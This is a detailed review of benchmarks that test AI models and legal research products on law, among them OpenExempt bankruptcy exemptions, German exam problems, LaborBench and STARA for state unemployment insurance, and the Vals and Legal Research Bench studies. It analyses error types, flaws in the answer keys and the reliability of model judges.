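Whole tax returns are harder still, because one mistake carries through to later lines. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used returns that accountants had written and gave the models the official forms and instructions instead of the statute. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 40% of the returns completely right and GPT-6 got 38%, although all three filled in about 83% of the individual boxes correctly. Web search raised GPT-6's score to 66% but Fable 5.1's only to 48%. When GPT-6 instead turned the forms into a program in a single attempt, the program got 95% of the returns right. After corrections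 based on a separate set of returns, it got all the test returns right. The percentages suggest that the two approaches were tested on slightly different numbers of returns, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

### Which property a bankrupt person may keep

Memorised questions stop being a problem if a program can write new ones with their answers. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built such a program for US bankruptcy law in *OpenExempt*. People who file for bankruptcy may protect some of their property from creditors by claiming exemptions, for example up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and some states let people choose the federal list instead.

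For OpenExempt, legal experts coded the federal exemptions and those of five states as structured rules, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that fit them. To make a problem, the program picks some people, their past addresses and their possessions, and inserts them into sentences that a legal professional has vetted. A solver then finds the permitted way of assigning exemptions to possessions that protects the most value. The team left out vague provisions, such as those that protect what is "reasonably necessary", so that every problem has one right answer. As a result, OpenExempt tests almost nothing about how chatbots apply vague standards.

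The problems get harder in several ways:

- **More possessions**, which compete for the same exemptions.
- **More house moves**, because the applicable state law depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing.
- **Irrelevant facts and opinions.** In one problem a couple moved from Arizona to Wisconsin in September 2021 and filed in March 2024, so Wisconsin's exemptions apply. The text also mentions a boating course in Arizona and a savings account that belongs to a nephew, neither of which matters.

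The table gives the best F1 score that any of 13 models achieved at each level. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which states' or federal exemptions are available | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Match each possession to its exemptions | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Work out how much each exemption can protect | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Find the smallest total left unprotected | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
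| Set out the best complete plan | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

No single complication explains the sharp drop in scores. Going from two possessions to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the complete plan by only 0.03. The reasoning models did well with one or two past addresses, but their scores fell by at least 0.145 when the number rose from three to four. Irrelevant facts did not mislead the strongest models in the simpler tasks, but the same sentences caused errors when the models had to produce a whole plan. Real bankruptcies tend to combine these difficulties, so the advanced column better indicates how those models would have handled one.

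Oddly, several of the best models in the paper did worse at finding the unprotected total when the prompt included the solutions to earlier steps. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training has made these models better at reasoning from start to finish than at continuing from a partial solution. Xiao and Cai found a simpler possible cause, an error in the answer key, which may explain part of the result. In one problem, a married couple own a car worth $8,200. Under OpenExempt's own labels, each spouse can claim $4,450, together enough to cover the whole car, and the final reference answer protects all of it. But the intermediate solution supplied in the prompt gives $4,450 as the most that the exemption can protect. A model that uses this figure leaves $3,750 exposed and gets the total wrong.

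The same kind of conflict affected 33 of the 100 problems Xiao and Cai examined. They then rewrote 69 problems to use federal exemptions only. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 when the prompt included the original intermediate amounts, 68 when it included corrected amounts, and all 69 when it included none. GPT-6 Luna and the open model Gemma 4 31B also solved all 69 without intermediate amounts. The rewritten problems are easier because they leave out the choice between state and federal law, but the results suggest that the scores in the table understate what current models can do.

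### German case problems

Tax and exemption problems end in a number or a list. German law exams require a written argument, and students learn to build it by subsumption, the ordered matching of facts to each condition of a provision. The method has four steps, which fit Alice's exemption for Bob as follows:

1. **State the rule to be tested.** Alice may claim an exemption for Bob if he is her spouse, they file no joint return, he has no income and he is nobody else's dependent.
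2. **Define its terms.** Whether two people are spouses depends on their status at the end of the year.
3. **Match the facts to each condition.** They married in February and stayed married, they file separately, Bob earned nothing, and nothing suggests that anyone else supports him.
4. **State the result.** Alice may claim the exemption.

A fluent answer can skip the third step and still sound complete, so examiners give marks for each step as well as the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 12 models on 581 published exam problems, 15 new ones and 531 short questions of legal principle. A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the long answers out of 100 against a ten-part rubric, with 50 as the pass mark. People, mostly law students, also wrote 220 solutions to the new problems, with two hours per problem and access to legal databases. The researchers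 randomly assigned each problem to be solved with or without AI help.

| | New problems: mean score | Passed | Published exams: mean score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 93% | 58.7 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 93% | 61.8 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 100% | 60.4 | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.1 | 67% | 50.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 20% | 36.1 | 4% |
| People using AI | 65.7 | 88% | | |
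| People without AI | 50.0 | 52% | | |

Fifteen new problems are too few to rank the top three models. Their lead over unaided students is large enough to take seriously, but the students were working against the clock, and an experienced lawyer might do much better. AI help raised the students' scores by about 16 points, which brought them level with the best models working alone. There is therefore no sign that the students' input improved on what those models could do by themselves.

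When the best models answered badly, they tended to write more than 2,000 words but do little to match the facts to the statute's conditions. Open models more often wrote well-organised answers about the wrong provision. A reader without legal training would struggle to spot either fault. Smaller open models do particularly badly on German tax law. *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports that most general-purpose open models earned less than a quarter of the available exam marks.

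On the short questions, models gave the right yes-or-no answer 69% to 83% of the time. Sometimes a model reasoned soundly but then stated the opposite conclusion, or reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, and someone who reads only the first line of a chatbot's answer would miss both problems.

### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge assigned all the long-answer scores in the table, so their accuracy depends on its marking. Nagl and colleagues checked it on 45 solutions, each marked by three people who didn't know who or what had written it. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was neither harsher nor more generous overall, but on a typical solution it differed from the human average by about 11 points. The human markers also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 24 points between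 the highest and lowest marks for a solution.

By that standard, the judge seems comparable to a human marker, but its results differ between solutions written by people and those written by models. The researchers ran a statistical test of whether the judge could replace a human marker. On solutions by people, it matched or beat three of the five markers. On solutions by models, it matched none of them, and the other five judges they tried also did worse on these solutions. The samples are small, with only 15 model-written solutions, but the result on those matters most because the rankings consist entirely of model-written solutions.

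The ranking is probably sound, because all six judges put the 12 models in nearly the same order. The absolute scores and the claim that a given model would pass a German exam deserve less trust. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher correlation of 0.82 between a model judge and legal experts on Chinese case analysis, but from only 20 cases. The experts' marks correlated with each other at 0.96.

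A 2025 study gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did well enough on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the written judgment. When language models were used to mark the judgments, their marks often differed from the examining committee's. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the failures are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform. The disagreement over marking is still a reason to use human examiners in any test of written legal argument.

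### Applying a text and remembering it

In most of these tests, the model had the text of the law, but without it a model has to rely on memory. Xu and colleagues tested how well models recall Chinese law, using all 306 national statutes in every available version. In one task, models had to identify exactly where in a statute a provision appears. The best of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Chinese courts also cite the paragraph and subparagraph, which the models identified far less accurately. On average, they were about a third as accurate for paragraphs as for articles.

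When the models had to recite provisions, they mixed in text from other articles, used the wrong version or invented wording. OpenAI's models of the time often cited repealed or non-existent provisions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A model that applies provisions well can still recall the wrong paragraph, match the facts to it perfectly and produce a well-argued wrong answer. Giving the model the statute's text can help a lot. On SARA, GPT-3 got 71 of the 100 yes-or-no cases right with a simple prompt that included the statute, and 38 with the same prompt without the statute.

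## Finding the law of fifty states: the unemployment insurance test

A worker asking a chatbot whether the state can reclaim benefits it paid by mistake usually doesn't have the statute to paste in, so the chatbot has to find the provision before reading it. LaborBench, a set of questions about unemployment insurance in the US states, tests both steps together.

Unemployment insurance pays workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each state runs its own scheme within a federal framework, so the state laws cover the same topics in different words. Every year the US Department of Labor publishes a *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance (UI) Laws*, which sets out who is covered, who is eligible and how each scheme is financed. About half a dozen of the Department's lawyers spend roughly six months producing its 200 pages of tables, according to *AI for Statutory Simplification*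 (Hariri and Ho, 2025).

### From tables to questions

Hariri and Ho, both at Stanford, turned the 2023 edition into about 3,700 questions. For example, one table lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one, which depends on paying $1,500 in wages or employing someone in 20 different weeks. Alaska is on the list and Alabama is not, so the reference answer to "Does this state define employer differently?" is "yes" for Alaska and "no" for Alabama.

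This method makes the test realistic and inexpensive to build, but if the lawyers overlooked a state, the test counts its absence from the table as a "no". The Department has not published citations for its entries, so checking an answer requires searching the state's code again.

### General models with retrieval

Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024 on the yes-or-no questions: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. They first cut each state's unemployment insurance laws into short passages. For each question, a retrieval program picked the five passages that best matched it and gave the model the full sections they came from. The model then explained its reasoning and answered "yes" or "no".

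The three models tested without retrieval averaged 54% accuracy. With retrieval, accuracy averaged 66% across all set-ups, and the best combination of model and retrieval program reached 72%. Most of the improvement was in recall, which rose from 52% to 81%, while precision rose only from 45% to 57%. With text to read, the models missed fewer provisions, but they still often answered "yes" when the text did not support it.

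To separate search errors from reading errors, Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand. The retrieval program had found the right section 93% of the time, but the models cited it only 73% of the time. Even when they cited the right section, just under 80% of their answers were correct. With only 30 answers, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that reading was a bigger problem than searching. In one case, Gemini correctly gave Colorado's threshold for an employer as 20 days, each in a different week, but gave the federal threshold as 20 weeks, even though the two statutes use nearly the same words.

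Newer models do much better when they can run their own searches. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on 413 research questions about US law, written by practising lawyers, and gave the models tools for searching the web and court decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, compared with 8.7% without the tools. The 13 models got 27.2% of all questions fully correct, but 21.5% of those that required comparing jurisdictions, though there were only 48 of these. By 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score in the test's public ranking (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026), with 55.77%.

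These scores look worse than LaborBench's partly because the marking is stricter. An answer fails if it misses any of about nine required points or cites a source that fails verification. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85%. The LaborBench results for general models are nonetheless a poor guide to current ones, because the models tested were mostly small and are now two years old.

### How STARA searches

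STARA, short for Statutory Research Assistant, is a system for finding every provision on a topic in a whole legal code. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how it works:

1. **Split the code.** A program divides the code along its own hierarchy, down to the smallest numbered unit, and then groups the units into passages of about 1,000 words.
2. **Attach the context.** Each passage gets the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, and any opening or closing words that complete its sentences. The program follows cross-references to find them.
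3. **Filter.** A broad keyword search removes passages that are very unlikely to matter.
4. **Classify.** A language model reads each remaining passage and decides whether it meets the user's criteria. The 2025 version used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The second step matters because many provisions are only sentence fragments. One paragraph of the US Code is just a phrase about cost savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". Ordinary retrieval returns it with the paragraphs on either side, which do not explain it. STARA adds the opening words of the sentence, which require the President to send Congress a reorganization plan, and the definition of the Corporation, a federal development finance body.

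Surani and colleagues measured the effect of this context by asking a model to find every federal crime in the US Code. With the bare text, only 58% of the provisions it selected defined crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76%, the opening and closing words to 96%, and the headings, definitions and cross-references to 98%. The model found over 98% of the crimes in every version, but it needed the context to rule out similar provisions, such as civil penalties.

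The fourth step is the main difference from a chatbot's search. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from RegLab, the Stanford lab that built STARA, explains that most AI research tools collect some relevant documents and summarise them, whereas STARA labels passages in bulk, then combines the results. On the federal crimes task, STARA found 99.8% of the 1,469 provisions in a list people had compiled earlier. The 2025 versions of Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research tools found 14% and 4%. One question about all fifty states takes STARA about 3.3 hours to process unless several tasks run at once.

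### Too many "yes" answers, or too few

Afane and colleagues tested STARA and the survey tools in two legal research products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types. They did not retest any general-purpose chatbots. The table compares their results with the earlier results for standard retrieval.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
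| Standard retrieval, 2024 models | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |

The 66% for standard retrieval comes from the paper's table, while the abstract gives 70%. The table labels this as the result for the best model in the earlier study, but the numbers match the average of all the retrieval set-ups in that study.

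Westlaw and Lexis have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw answered "yes" to nearly three-quarters of all the questions. It found 91% of the true "yes" cases, but the reference answer was "no" for 596 of its "yes" answers, about half of them. Lexis gave only 97 false "yes" answers but found just 29% of the true cases. A lawyer who relies on Westlaw's list of states has to discard about half of it, while Lexis's list omits most of the states that belong on it, and the lawyer has no way of telling which ones.

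Neither product did much better than a program that always answers "no", which would be 58% accurate, the same as Westlaw. The 58% follows from Westlaw's scores. Westlaw correctly answered "yes" to 91% of the questions whose reference answer is "yes", and its 50% precision means it gave an equal number of false "yes" answers. Adding the 9% it missed makes its total errors equal to the number of questions whose reference answer is "yes". Its error rate was 42%, so 42% of the reference answers are "yes" and 58% are "no".

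In the original answer key, 42% of the answers are "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would have an F1 score of about 0.59 (2 × 0.42 / 1.42). Afane and colleagues give this baseline as 0.67 in their table and 0.73 in their text, and conclude that both Westlaw and Lexis fell below it. The 0.67 is right only if half the answers are "yes", which is roughly true after the corrections described below. Against the original answers, Westlaw (0.64) and standard retrieval (0.67) are slightly above the baseline, and only Lexis is below it.

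The comparison also put Westlaw at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query. For a question about farm workers, the other two systems received more than 1,500 characters of explanation, including what counts as a farm and which differences from federal law matter, while Westlaw received two lines. For a question about alcohol and drug provisions, the Westlaw prompt printed in the paper is instead about whether a state looks beyond the last employer when it disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. If the researchers used that prompt, Westlaw's answers to that question can't be used to judge its accuracy.

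### Errors of retrieval and errors of reasoning

A retrieval error occurs when the system doesn't find the provision that settles the question. A reasoning error occurs when it finds relevant text but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Better search doesn't fix reasoning errors, so the two need different remedies.

One LaborBench question asks whether a state may deduct overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. Alabama may, because its code requires the state to "deduct and withhold" such debts. Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw answered "yes" for Alaska and cited four provisions. One allows deductions for child support, another covers arrangements with other states, a third lets the state recover overpaid unemployment benefits, and the last governs debt collection within the food programme. None of them permits deducting overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments.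 Westlaw treated the power to deduct one kind of debt as evidence of a power to deduct another. A reader would have to look up all four provisions to discover the mistake.

Lexis got Texas wrong by treating an exception as a general rule. To qualify for benefits, people need enough wages in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed quarters. Many states let those who fall short use a different period, and the question asks which states do. Texas allows this only for people who couldn't work because of illness or injury, letting them count the quarters before they became unable to work. A healthy worker with too little pay in the base period would wrongly conclude from Lexis's answer that Texas offered a second chance to qualify.

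Westlaw's answer for Iowa confused the test for eligibility with the formula for the weekly payment. Iowa requires a claimant's total wages in the base period to be at least 1.25 times the wages in the highest-earning quarter. The answer misread this rule as meaning that Iowa calculates the weekly payment from several quarters, but the rule only determines whether someone receives benefits.

STARA made reasoning errors too, often by relying on expired rules that were still printed in the code. When asked how Michigan calculates benefits, it cited a formula for claims that began before October 2000. It mentioned the date but did not treat it as decisive. The question did not specify whether historical provisions counted, so the test is partly at fault, but someone claiming benefits today would need the current formula.

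Most of STARA's missed provisions seem to be retrieval errors. Afane and colleagues counted 69 misses, 24 of them on two questions: whether people may look only for part-time work, and whether the state covers more non-profit employers than federal law requires. States word these rules in many different ways, and the keyword filter probably removed some of them before the language model could read them. Other misses were not really errors, because Utah, Oregon and Nevada allow part-time job searches through regulations or agency policy. The Department counts these, but STARA searched only statutes.

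Lexis's answers also depended on how many states the user asked about. When the researchers asked 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of its answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw answered "yes" to all 24 questions in both versions, and seven of those answers were wrong. Asking about one or a few states at a time is an easy precaution, although 24 questions are too few to show how much it helps.

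### When the reference answer is wrong

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers where the Department's compilation implied "no". The researchers looked up the statute in every case and concluded that in 135 of them STARA was right and the Department's lawyers had missed a provision. STARA had made a reasoning error in another 44 and cited the wrong state's law in the other two.

One clear omission from the compilation is West Virginia, whose code, like Alabama's, authorises the state to deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments. The largest group of omissions concerned waivers, which let people keep benefits that the state overpaid. The compilation listed California as waiving repayment only for financial hardship, but California's statute also allows a waiver when the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. A claimant who relied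 on the compilation might repay money they could have kept.

Correcting these 135 answers raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%. Adding the omissions to the original "yes" answers gives about 830 true cases. The Department's lawyers missed about 16% of these, and STARA missed about 11%. Both percentages are minimums, because the count leaves out any provision that both missed.

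Some of the corrections depend on judgment. The researchers counted Minnesota as having a self-employment assistance programme because it runs a similar scheme under another name. They also counted Missouri's alternative base period, although parts of that statute depend on a federal stimulus law from 2009. The Department's lawyers might have had reasons to leave both out. Similarly, whether New York has a waiver for overpayments depends on whether the question is about the name or the effect of its laws. NELP's *Overpayments and Waivers* (2023), a brief from a group that campaigns for workers, lists New York among the states without a permanent waiver law, but adds that other New York laws stop the state from collecting overpayments when the worker acted in good faith.

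The check behind the 92% was also one-sided, because the researchers re-examined the cases in which STARA and the Department disagreed but did not systematically recheck those in which both answered "no". If both were wrong, the answer still counts as correct. The checkers were not neutral either, since Ho helped to build STARA and co-wrote both LaborBench papers. Outsiders can test the corrections because the statutes are public and STARA cites them, but a check by an independent team that did not know where each answer came from would be more convincing.

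Westlaw and Lexis did not get the same full check as STARA, so their 58% and 64% are not comparable with its 92%. On three questions where the researchers checked every system's apparent false "yes" answers, 7 of STARA's 9 turned out to be right, compared with 3 of Lexis's 8 and 5 of Westlaw's 47. A full check would therefore raise both products' scores, but probably not to STARA's level. Even if Westlaw had answered "yes" to all 135 questions that the Department got wrong, correcting them would raise its accuracy only to about 66%. Lexis had only 97 false "yes" answers, so the same calculation gives it at most 68%. The products could score higher only if they had also found provisions that both STARA and the Department missed.

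As with LegalBench, the reported error rates include mistakes in the answer key, but for LaborBench those mistakes have been counted. A system that was always right would have scored only about 92% against the original key. Mistakes in the key account for about half of STARA's apparent error rate of 17%, but probably a much smaller part of Westlaw's 42%, so they matter most for the best systems.

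On West Virginia, a model would be marked right for repeating the Department's public compilation from memory and wrong for answering from the statute. The 2024 models show little sign of having memorised the compilation, since they were only 54% accurate without retrieval. Hariri and Ho report that the Department seems willing to supply citations for its answers in future. Citations would make a "yes" quick to verify, but checking a "no" would still mean searching the state's whole unemployment law.

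## ChatGPT, legal research products and lawyers on the same questions

The Department of Labor's lawyers missed about one provision in six, so a chatbot's error rate means little unless it is compared with lawyers' error rate on the same task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) makes this comparison for general legal research, using 200 questions about US law to test ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of practising lawyers. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers. On Legal Research Bench, a harder test that Vals published in October 2026, the best models get only about 55% of the questions fully right. Much of the gap between the two results comes from the tests' different marking rules.

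### How the 2025 study worked

A group of US law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, contributed questions typical of everyday private practice, with reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. The questions fell into ten types, such as confirming a definition, summarising what a law requires, applying the law to stated facts and surveying the law in all fifty states. The prompts included instructions on where to look, for example "Search California primary law to answer this question."

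The legal research products were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals put each question to each AI product at least three times in July 2025, with no follow-up. The lawyers came from one US firm and had experience researching for clients. They received the same text, had two weeks to answer, and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI.

Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, on three criteria:

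- **Accuracy** earned up to three points. A correct answer with at most minor omissions got three, a right conclusion with small errors got two, and a right conclusion with errors serious enough to make the answer unreliable got one.
- **Authoritativeness**, also worth up to three points, depended on whether the answer cited valid, relevant sources, including those in the reference answer.
- **Appropriateness** earned up to two points if a lawyer could send the answer to a client or colleague without rewriting it.

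The criteria counted for 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* gives each group's scores as percentages.

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research products (average) | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| ChatGPT | 80 | 70 | 67 |
| Lawyers | 71 | 68 | 60 |

An accuracy of 80% here means that the average answer earned 2.4 of the three points, not that four answers in five were right. A product would get 80% if 80% of its answers were perfect and the rest were wrong, but also if 40% were perfect and the other 60% all contained small errors. These two products would pose very different risks to a client despite having the same average.

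ChatGPT matched the legal products on accuracy but cited weaker sources. Its sources were better than theirs only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. Rayan Krishnan of Vals told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025) that general models had become much better at using the web and made up less than before.

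### Where the lawyers did better

Lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals links their advantage to questions that required context, judgment or a comparison of several jurisdictions. For example, one question was whether California allows "rescission or treble damages if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". Rescission cancels the sale, and a "sponsor" here is someone who raises money from investors, so the question concerns securities. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they answered as if the question were about real estate, failed to find the right provision, or both. The reference answer is incomplete, since it omits whether treble damages are available.

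The lawyers also scored 100% on a question about campaign contribution limits, which ChatGPT mostly answered by referring the user to official sources. But they scored only 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. They relied on the statutory definition and one court ruling, and did not explain the exceptions that can bring a trade association under the Commission's jurisdiction. The AI products explained these exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers' omission was substantive, because a trade association asking this question would need to know the exceptions.

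According to Vals, the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. These margins imply an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but no product's total score was more than nine points above the lawyers' 69%. At least one of the margins must therefore be wrong or measure something else, and the overall averages are safer to rely on.

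### Questions about several jurisdictions

Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's did not fall. These questions are harder because they need the right provision from each place, and one omission can make the comparison wrong. ChatGPT may have had an advantage because articles comparing state laws are already on the web. But with only 14 questions, one blank answer would take between five and six points off the average of a product that normally scores 78%.

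The only fifty-state question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Counsel Stack left the answer blank when its system timed out. Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of searching each state's law, and none of the legal products found all the states. The lawyers and ChatGPT gave substantively correct answers but cited few authoritative sources, and the lawyers scored 55%.

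The reference answer was out of date by the time of the test. It gave the law as of March 2025 and named Colorado, Maryland and New York, but Colorado's law expired on 1 July, just before Vals collected the answers. ChatGPT was therefore right to name only two states. Vals suggests that a legal product would do much better with a workflow built to search all fifty states. STARA used this approach for the unemployment insurance questions.

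### The products that were missing

The study's 80% figure for legal research products is weak evidence about the ones most US lawyers use. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large provider, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex said the test did not suit tools designed for large organisations. Because Vals let every vendor withdraw before publication, vendors could keep products that did badly out of the results.

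An earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), did test the two market leaders. It put 202 queries to three of their products and to GPT-4 without search access. The researchers registered the queries in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products.

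A quick check that the cited case exists would not catch many of these errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep on state-owned land without permission, but the real Missouri Supreme Court decision it cited had struck the law down. Westlaw's product invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw product's hallucinations, often after it had found relevant documents. For Lexis+ AI, the most common factor was poor retrieval.

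Both companies disputed the results. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a LexisNexis executive said the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company promises linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". That promise would not have helped a reader of the Missouri answer, because the citation in it was real.

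Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for, and that they should have tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to that product. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research then had the highest hallucination rate of the three products. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question they rarely or never ask.

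Both sets of figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult queries and did not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But Dahn's reply did not include the questions or answers behind the 90%, so outsiders can't check it. The products have changed since 2024, and the unemployment insurance test suggests that the two companies' later survey tools still made many mistakes. Vals's study did not cover either company, so it can't show whether their products have improved on ordinary research questions.

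### Better than which lawyers?

Vals describes its baseline as the work of "the average lawyer", but the lawyers all came from one firm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Vals reports most of this, but it does not say how many lawyers took part and describes their experience only in general terms. If three people wrote all the answers, the 71% may reflect those three lawyers more than the profession.

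The lawyers spent about 23 minutes on each question, according to LawSites, or some 78 hours for all 200. Vals mentions no time limit for individual questions. Artificial Lawyer argues that the lawyers would have done better with a strong incentive to keep looking and a supervising partner who sent back weak answers. Hurlburt (2025) writes in *Readme* that the short times suggest the questions were fairly simple. If so, the study is weak evidence about problems that take a lawyer a day or more.

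The lawyers' short answers may also explain some of the gap. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products but more often got partial credit, and Vals suggests they left out points the reference answers contained. The AI products' answers were two to three times as long. The graders may also have recognized the AI answers by their length, although Vals had removed other clues.

Vals does not say who paid for the study, but it discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. The blind grading gives some protection against favouritism, as does having each grader mark every answer to a given question, because a harsh grader would lower all the participants' scores. Grading legal writing is still imprecise. Nagl cites a study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, and individual professors' marks agreed only moderately with one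 another (an intraclass correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Other comparisons with people also depend on what those people were allowed to do. In a study described in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, researchers asked 16 contract law professors to answer one another's questions with little time and no background research, as they would if a student stopped them after class. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing their source, and preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about 75% of the time. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that models performed about as well as a human expert on every task except legal research, where they tended to invent information.

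None of these tests involved a client. In Vals's study, someone had already turned the problem into a clear question and usually identified the relevant law. A lawyer would normally do this, partly by asking about facts the client had not thought to mention. Vals tested part of this by accident when one prompt named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the right law, but Vals left the question out of the results because the mistake was unintended.

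On the study's short written questions, ChatGPT and three legal products gave more complete and slightly better-sourced answers than lawyers from one firm who worked without AI. This result is too narrow to show that AI is better than lawyers in general. The study also did not test whether a lawyer using ChatGPT does better than either alone. Current models would probably have a larger lead.

### Why the newer scores are so much lower

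The top-scoring model on Legal Research Bench in early November correctly answered 116 of the 208 questions in its private test set, or about 56%. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, answered one fewer correctly. These models are more than a year newer than the version of ChatGPT that scored 80% in the 2025 legal research study, so the lower score is not a sign that chatbots have got worse.

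The biggest difference between the 2025 study and Legal Research Bench is the marking. An answer with small errors got two points out of three in the 2025 study, but gets none in Legal Research Bench, which requires every point in the rubric. If a model got each point of a typical nine-point rubric right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all nine right only 23% of the time (0.85⁹). Claude Opus 4.8, whose partial credit was 85%, got 43% of its answers fully right, because its omissions clustered in the harder questions. Its partial credit is the fairer figure to compare with ChatGPT's 80%, though the questions differ. Pass rates also depend on the length of the rubric. In tests of 13 models, Drozdov and colleagues found that 42% of answers passed when the rubric had six points or fewer, and 15% when it had 13 or more.

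The questions are also harder. In one, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier. Both trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulier stops paying. A model has to recognise this as a "finance lease", a term defined in Virginia's commercial code, which requires a business that has accepted the goods to keep paying even if they are defective. The rubric has 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8 failed with an answer that cited eight valid authorities but missed one point, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, failed with one that covered all 12 points but cited nothing.

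Marking was all-or-nothing, but many of the failures were serious. The 13 models missed at least one of the most important points, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of the questions, which accounts for about 41% of all failures. Most of the other failed answers lacked a less heavily weighted point, often a specific statute, a controlling case or the correct reading of a rule. Only 4.3% of answers covered every point and failed solely because a link was invalid or led to the wrong source. A user who checks only that the sources exist would therefore miss most of the errors.

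More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 used its tools about 112 times per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Opus 4.8 used its tools about 29 times. All 13 models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or the laws of different states, so ChatGPT's steady score on the 14 multi-jurisdiction questions in 2025 is less likely to have reflected a general strength.

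Results also vary by subject. In the November ranking kept by Drozdov and colleagues, models got an average of 49% of health law questions fully right, but only 16% of family law questions. The best model reached 45% on family law, though the test set has only 22 such questions.

GPT-5.4 marks all the answers. In a check on 45 of them, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on whether the whole answer passed 39 times, nearly as often as the individual lawyers did. It was slightly too strict, so the true scores may be a little higher.

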